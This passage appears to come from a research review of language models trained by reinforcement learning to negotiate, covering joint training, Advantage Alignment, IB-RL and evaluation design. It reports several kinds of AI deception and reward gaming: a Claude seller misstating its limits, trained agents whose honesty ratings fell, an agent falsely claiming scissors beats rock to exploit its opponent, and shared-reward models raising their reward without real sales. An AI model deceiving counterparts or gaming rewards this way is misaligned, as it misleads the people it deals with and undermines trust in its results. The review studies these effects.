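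| | The April buyer | Bergemann and colleagues' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Untrained Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 8B and 14B, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 |
| Role in training | Always the buyer | Buyer or seller, chosen at random |
| Opponent | Untrained Qwen3 30B | GPT-4.1 |
| Surplus reward for a deal at a loss | −1 | 0 |
| Other rewards | None | Readable commands, working commands and consistency |
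| Penalty for leaving the starting model | None | Yes |

The starting models explain part of the contrast. The April buyer opened near its budget, so it could gain a lot by demanding more. Bergemann and colleagues' agents had already learned to hold out, and most of them were losing many deals, so they could gain by conceding a little. The April buyer also conceded when its deals collapsed, but only a little, and it later became more demanding again. The starting models don't explain why Bergemann and colleagues' agents kept conceding until they were back near their untrained level.

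The penalty for moving away from the starting model is the least likely cause. Bergemann and colleagues' agents started from an imitation-trained model that bargained hard, so the penalty should have slowed their return to conceding. In the April study, the lack of a penalty may have helped the buyer move so far from its original opening offers.

The opponent is a more plausible cause. GRPO makes holding out more likely when attempts that hold out score higher than the other attempts at the same negotiation. The Qwen3 seller often accepted prices close to its cost, so a low offer had a good chance of succeeding. GPT-4.1 was firmer, keeping 58 percent of the surplus as a seller in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament. If GPT-4.1 refused more of the agent's demands, those attempts would have scored zero, and training would have favored safer deals.

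The July study weakens this explanation somewhat, because its seller became more demanding against buyers that had learned to bargain hard. But those buyers may have been easier opponents than their training suggests. They raised their offers a lot when the seller held firm, and one of the three could always pay the list price or more.

The other reward terms are also a plausible cause. For both the April buyer and the July seller, the reward was the money gained plus a penalty for breaking the rules. Bergemann and colleagues' consistency term may have favored accepting early, and their reward did not discourage deals at a loss. An agent might have learned that such deals were harmless and conceded more readily in other negotiations too.

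The opponent and the extra reward terms together seem the most likely reasons for the difference, but no one has tested them separately. The most informative experiment would be to repeat the April buyer's training with GPT-4.1 as the seller and change nothing else. If the buyer still hardened, the next step would be to add Bergemann and colleagues' consistency term.

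## 2025 to 2026: training both sides, and meeting partners from outside

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents both against a fixed partner and jointly, using the same model and rules. The jointly trained agents settled on terms that favored sellers and closed fewer deals than before. Other groups had more success by changing how each agent uses its partner's rewards, or by having agents practice with older versions of their partner.

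### Two prices at once

In the game that Miceli-Barone and colleagues designed, the buyer and the seller each write a message and name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they try again, up to a limit of six rounds in the tests of untrained models and four in training. If they never agree, both get zero.

This is close to a repeated Nash demand game. The rice from earlier is worth $2.00 to the buyer and $1.00 to the seller, so the surplus is $1.00. A buyer who bids $1.60 demands 40 cents of it, and a seller who asks $1.50 demands 50 cents. These demands are compatible because they total only 90 cents, and the midpoint rule splits the remaining 10 cents equally. The price is $1.55, which gives the buyer 45 cents and the seller 55.

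The researchers varied whether both players, only one, or neither knew the other side's reservation price. Players who weren't told the price were given the range it came from. A surplus always existed, so every failed negotiation was a loss.

Five untrained models each played 320 negotiations against copies of themselves, and they reached a deal 97.5 to 100 percent of the time in every condition. When both sides knew both limits, they split the surplus almost evenly. When only one side knew, that side did worse, the opposite of what bargaining theory predicts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the buyer obtained 70 percent of the surplus when only the seller was informed and 32 percent when only the buyer was. The researchers suggest that the uninformed side opened with an extreme price and the informed side conceded towards it.

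GPT-5.2 also rated each agent's honesty about its own limit on a scale where 0 was an outright lie, 2 was withholding information without misleading anyone, and 4 was openness against its own interest. When only one side was informed, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In another negotiation, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller could have sold a loaf of bread elsewhere for $1.32. It told the buyer that $1.50 barely covered the flour and its time, and later that it couldn't go below $2.30.

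### Training one side

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used GRPO and a variant called CISPO to train Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, to maximize its share of the surplus. GRPO stops learning from a word once its probability has moved far enough in one update, while CISPO limits the word's influence but keeps learning from it. They ran 16 negotiations per scenario and replaced the rewards with their ranks so that one extreme price could not dominate an update.

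At first only one side learned, while an untrained copy of the model played the other. The trained side knew both sides' limits, but its partner did not. The table compares results in the same condition with those of two untrained copies.

| Trained agent | Algorithm | Seller's share in completed deals | Trained agent's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −45 points | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −46 points | −0.36 |
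| Seller | GRPO | +35 points | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +47 points | −0.72 |

The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the most the buyer should have paid. A midpoint price can't be higher than the bid, so buyers must have bid more than their limit. Unlike the April 2026 study, this one had no program to stop the untrained side from breaking its limit, so the seller could profit from the buyer's mistakes. A simple check on the buyer's bids would remove that part of the gain.

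The harder demands also lowered the deal rate, by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO. In the two conditions where the seller did not know the buyer's limit, both trained sellers seem to have earned less than the untrained model. These earnings are rough. Every deal divides a surplus of 1, so the changes in the two sides' earnings should add up to the change in deal rate, but the published changes don't.

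Ranking the rewards made the effects larger, but they also appeared without it. Without ranking, buyers trained with GRPO still moved the price by 37 points, and their honesty ratings fell by 0.30. Buyers trained with CISPO moved it by 40 points, and their ratings fell by 0.18. Some of the drop in honesty may come from how GPT-5.2 rates tougher conversations. In one condition, the seller's honesty rating also fell by about 0.1 when it faced a trained buyer, although the seller's weights had not changed.

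### Training both sides at once

In joint training, one set of weights learned to play both roles. Each copy's prompt stated its role, which let the model learn to behave differently as a buyer and as a seller. The trained model got lower prices as a buyer against an untrained seller, and higher prices as a seller against an untrained buyer. The effect was usually larger for the seller. The next table shows how the seller's share of completed deals changed when two trained copies negotiated with each other.

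| Who knew the other's limit | GRPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|
| Both | +7 points | +6 points |
| Only the seller | +1 point | −4 points |
| Only the buyer | +19 points | +22 points |
| Neither | +15 points | +23 points |

The seller gained with both algorithms in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, with an informed seller, the GRPO result could be chance, and the CISPO pair moved slightly in the buyer's favor.

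Total welfare fell because the pair closed fewer deals. With CISPO, when only the buyer was informed, the two sides together obtained 90.0 percent of the available surplus before training and 83.1 percent after. Counting failed negotiations as zero, the seller's average share rose by 15 points and the buyer's fell by 22.

The main text of the paper gives 14 points as the largest loss from joint self-play. The appendix gives that figure for a trained seller facing an untrained buyer, and 8 points for two trained copies. The appendix's figures for each side support its version, so the loss when both sides were trained was probably 8 points.

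One negotiation over salt shows how training changed the offers. The buyer's limit was $6.17 and the seller's was $4.52. The untrained buyer opened by bidding its full limit, the untrained seller asked for $5.50, and they traded at $5.84. The trained buyer opened lower, at $5.50, but the trained seller opened at $7.00. They closed in the second round at $6.50. The buyer should have refused that price, because it was 33 cents above its limit and meant a loss.

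Both before and after training, the two sides wrote vague remarks about a fair price that worked for everyone. A penalty for moving away from the original model may have helped to preserve this wording, but it didn't keep the offers reasonable. By contrast, *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that training small language models increased the share of messages with phrases such as "final offer" from 3 to 23 percent in a Craigslist bargaining task and from 2 to 43 percent in a job-interview negotiation. The messages generally stayed polite, and the trained agents rejected offers more often than the untrained models, which almost never did.

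### Would another run favor the buyer?

The seller's advantage is hard to explain from the rules. Both sides move at the same time, the midpoint favors neither, and their limits come from ranges of equal width. The main asymmetry is that a seller can ask for any amount, while a buyer can't bid below zero.

The seller's advantage could instead come from the starting model. In the salt negotiation, the untrained buyer revealed its limit in its first bid. If Qwen3-8B often does this as a buyer, the seller would already be ahead when training begins. The advantage could also be due to chance, if the seller happened to become firmer first and the buyer learned to give way.

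Repeating the training would help to distinguish these explanations. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report one jointly trained agent for each algorithm, and both favored the seller. If each run were equally likely to favor either side, two runs would agree half the time, but ten would all agree only about 0.2 percent of the time. Ten seller-favoring results would therefore suggest a systematic cause. Mixed results would suggest that each run settles on a convention by chance, as in the example of two buyers and two sellers from separate runs. The researchers did repeat one finding across about ten training runs, but it concerned the buyer's credulity rather than the division of the surplus. Trained buyers became more trusting when neither side knew the other's limit.

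### Learning that the partner also learns

In ordinary joint training, each agent adapts to its partner's current behavior and ignores how its own choices will shape what the partner learns next. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) studied the consequences in ten-round games in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*.

In their game Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in every round. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each claims a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Both players see the hands and the claims before the next round.

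If both players always claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand claims nothing, the other gets 100 points, for an average of 50. The player who claims nothing gives up 5 points in that round, but both players gain if they take turns doing this. In a zero-sum game, two players can't both gain. SPIRAL, a 2025 project, trains language models by self-play on zero-sum games, so its agents have no reason to learn this sort of cooperation.

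Piche and colleagues found that ordinary joint training with a version of GRPO produced greedy agents in all three of their games, using models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other their hands honestly and then each claimed all the coins.

The alternative, Advantage Alignment, adds a second term to the score that an agent's words receive in round *t*:

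*Cₜ* = *Aₜ* + βγ *Bₜ* Σ γ^(*t* − *k*) *Aₖ*

The sum runs over the earlier rounds *k*. *Aₜ* is the agent's advantage, which compares its points from round *t* onwards with its points in other plays of the same game. *Bₜ* is the partner's advantage. The discount γ gives less weight to distant rounds, and β sets the strength of the new term.

Suppose β and γ are both 1, and the agent gives up coins this round, which lowers its own advantage to −1 and raises its partner's to +3. Ordinary training would score this as −1 and discourage it. If the agent's advantages in earlier rounds sum to +2, the new score is −1 + 3 × 2 = +5, and generosity becomes more likely. If they sum to −2, the new score is −1 + 3 × (−2) = −7, and it becomes much less likely.

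The method assumes that the partner tends to choose whatever brings it a high reward. When the agent is generous after good treatment, a learning partner gets more reward for treating it well, so it will do so more often. Greed after bad treatment discourages the partner from repeating it. Calculating these effects during training requires both players' rewards, but the finished agent doesn't need them.

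Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 agents with this method eight times. They compared these agents with greedy agents from ordinary training and with cooperative agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards. The scores are average points per round.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
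| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The cooperative agents did best together but lost badly to greedy ones. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment got most of the benefit of cooperation and lost little to greedy partners. They also took somewhat more than their share from the cooperative agents, so the method does not make an agent fair to everyone.

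The researchers also trained a new agent with a frozen opponent. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort, the agent learned to exploit its opponent. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent found that cooperating earned the highest reward.

The training was less reliable than these averages might imply. In two of the eight runs, the agents ended up greedy. In unsuccessful runs, the agents' language eventually drifted, and they often failed to follow the required format. With the same settings, all three runs of another model, Olmo 3, ended in malformed output. Practicing against older versions of themselves helped the agents in one game, but without the extra term they became greedy in every game.

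This remedy works only if the players meet again and can see what happened last time. A buyer and a seller who meet once can't reward or punish earlier behavior, so an agent would need another reason to hold back. An agent that knows how its partner learns can also exploit that partner. Piche and colleagues cite ShapeLLM, a 2025 method whose agents steered opponents into outcomes that left those opponents open to exploitation.

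The tests also leave the question of conventions open, because each agent only met agents with the same run number. An Advantage Alignment agent that played "itself" met its own copy, never an Advantage Alignment agent from another run.

### Two models with separate rewards

*IB-RL*, the ByteDance study from August 2026, trains a separate model for each role. The two models take part in the same conversations, but each learns only from its own reward and its own words. Most training games pair the current versions of both models, and the rest pair one model with an older version of the other. In the game of books, hats and balls, both started as copies of Qwen-3.5, with no examples to imitate.

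The researchers compared these agents with agents trained against a fixed partner. They tested all the agents on 1,000 new scenarios with DeepSeek V4 Pro and with GLM-5.2, which no agent had met in training. Each cell below gives the deal rate, then the agent's average points out of 10 in completed deals. The models have 9 billion parameters.

| How the agent trained | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek | With its training partner | With its own copy |
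|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against fixed Qwen | 79.4% / 3.6 | 59.6% / 3.2 | 89.7% / 7.6 | 56.3% / 6.0 |
| Against fixed DeepSeek | 88.4% / 5.9 | 86.4% / 6.1 | 86.4% / 6.1 | 46.2% / 6.6 |
| Jointly, first agent | 94.8% / 5.9 | 98.4% / 5.8 | 97.4% / 5.6 | 71.9% / 7.0 |
| Jointly, second agent | 92.9% / 6.7 | 92.7% / 6.2 | 97.4% / 8.1 | 70.6% / 7.0 |

The agent trained with the fixed Qwen model mostly learned to beat that model. It averaged 6.8 points with its training partner but only 1.9 with DeepSeek, counting failures as zero. The jointly trained agents did much better with both outside models, and closed more deals than either agent trained with a fixed partner.

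The results are weaker evidence against training with a fixed partner than the researchers suggest. The agent that trained against DeepSeek closed 88.4 percent of its deals with GLM-5.2, slightly more than with DeepSeek. Its deal rate collapsed only when it met a copy of itself, and that may be more because both agents were demanding than because the partner was unfamiliar. Training against a capable fixed partner therefore seems to have taught it something that carries over to other partners. The o3-mini results of Bergemann and colleagues and the GPT-5.4 results of the April buyer also suggest this, to different degrees.

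Joint training also produced habits that suited one partner. The two agents reached a deal in 97.4 percent of their games together, but in only about 71 percent when each played its own copy. That is not far below the 75.3 percent untrained DeepSeek managed with its own copy, but the 26-point gap shows how much a score with the training partner can overstate an agent's ability.

The two agents also divided the points unevenly. In completed deals, the second agent averaged 8.1 points and the first 5.6, although the game is symmetric and both began as the same model. With the smaller models, which had 4 billion parameters, the second agent averaged 7.7 and the first 4.4. The researchers don't discuss this difference. As with the seller's advantage in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, some difference in the training schedule may have helped the second agent, or it may have come out ahead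 at both model sizes by chance.

Some of the higher deal rates may reflect better formatting rather than better bargaining. The agents had to learn a strict format for offers without examples, and a message that was still malformed after two retries counted as no deal.

The researchers also tried the method on telephone sales, training a model to persuade customers to accept a follow-up contact on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. GPT-5.5 played the customers in the test. The jointly trained seller succeeded at least once in three calls with 89.6 percent of the customer profiles, compared with 84.6 percent for the best seller trained with a fixed partner. The customer model was rewarded during training for behaving realistically, so the training did not set two hard bargainers against each other.

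When both models in the sales experiment shared one reward instead of having separate ones, they developed patterns that raised it without making real sales, and success in the test fell to 38.0 percent. In another run, the researchers left out the older partners and updated both models in step. The seller's reward began to collapse after about 25 iterations, and its messages turned into repetitive templates. Joint training can thus damage an agent's language even when the agent starts from a fluent model.

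A seller that practiced with three different fixed models succeeded with only 64.2 percent of the profiles, less than the sellers that practiced with just one. This result counts against the idea that varied partners make an agent more adaptable. The researchers suggest that lessons from the three partners interfered with one another. The seller may also have had too little practice with each of them. One experiment with three partners can't settle the question, but it shows that adding partners is not enough by itself.

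### Rating agents at an equilibrium

In a tournament, an agent's average score across all pairings depends on which other agents entered. If most of them are soft bargainers, for example, hard bargainers score better. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, addresses this by treating the choice of agent as a game in itself, or "meta-game". It estimates the payoffs from negotiations over a set of items, finds the meta-game's equilibria, and evaluates each agent against the mixture of opponents at equilibrium.

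Suppose the entrants are agents that always demand 7, 5 or 3 points out of 10. In one equilibrium, four-sevenths of the opponents demand 7 and three-sevenths demand 3. An agent that demands 7 succeeds only against opponents that demand 3, so it averages 3 points. An agent that demands 3 always gets 3. An agent that demands 5 also succeeds only against opponents that demand 3, so it averages 5 × 3/7, or about 2.1 points. Its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best choice, is about 0.9.

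But in another equilibrium, everyone demands 5. There the same agent earns 5 points and has no regret, while an agent that demands 7 gets nothing. A fair negotiator's rating therefore depends on which equilibrium its opponents have reached. So it also helps to know the total that the two sides obtain and whether either would rather have the other's items, which Smithline and colleagues measure as welfare and envy-freeness.

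### What a full test would cross

A more complete test could follow the approach of *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which trains agents for the item-division game by several methods and from several random starts, then records the payoffs for every pair. The paper also includes a tough strategy that never accepts an offer and a soft one that always does.

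The same design would work for language models that haggle over a price. A researcher could train a buyer and a seller together in each of five separate runs, then pair every buyer with every seller. Of the 25 pairs, 5 would have trained together. If those 5 do much better than the other 20, the agents have learned private conventions. If every run favors the seller, the cause is probably systematic.

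Each agent would then negotiate with models from other families. These should include weaker and stronger bargainers, because a partner's ability affects both the joint gains and how they are divided. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 30 models and 5,000 games, reports that more capable agents increase the joint gains and also take more from weaker partners. An untrained copy of the agent should play the same partners, to show what those partners would have received without the training.

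For every pairing, the researcher would report the deal rate and both sides' average surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero. Deals beyond either side's limit need a separate count, because otherwise a seller that exploits a confused buyer can look like a skilled negotiator. Some scenarios should also have no surplus, so that walking away is the right choice.

Such a test, with four outside models added in each role, would have 40 more pairings, or 65 in all. At 400 negotiations per pairing, it would take 26,000 negotiations, fewer than the April buyer needed for its training. A deal rate near 80 percent would then have a standard error of about 2 percentage points for each pairing.

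The table shows which parts of this test the studies of large language models have covered.

| Partner in the test | Agents trained against a fixed partner | Agents trained by self-play or jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Own copy | *IB-RL* | Liao and colleagues; Miceli-Barone and colleagues; Piche and colleagues; *IB-RL* |
| Same method, another run | None | None |
| Outside model | Bergemann and colleagues; the April buyer; Tabacof and Joglekar; *IB-RL* | *IB-RL* |
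| People | None | Liao and colleagues |

The second row is the most surprising gap, because filling it requires only a second training run. Diplomacy and Hanabi researchers ran this test years ago and found large losses, but none of these studies measures the loss for language models that bargain in English.

In Liao and colleagues' study, people played against GPT-3.5 trained by filtered imitation, so none of these studies tests people against a large language model that learned to bargain by reinforcement learning. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) comes closest in scale, with 216 people, several leading language models and a set of statistical agents in the same bargaining games. The statistical agents obtained the most surplus, with aggressive proposals that others often rejected. People and language models earned similar amounts, but each group's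 results came from games within that group, so they don't show how either would fare against the other. Testing the ten agents from the five training runs against people, at 100 conversations each, would take 1,000 games, fewer than the 1,175 that Liao and colleagues collected.
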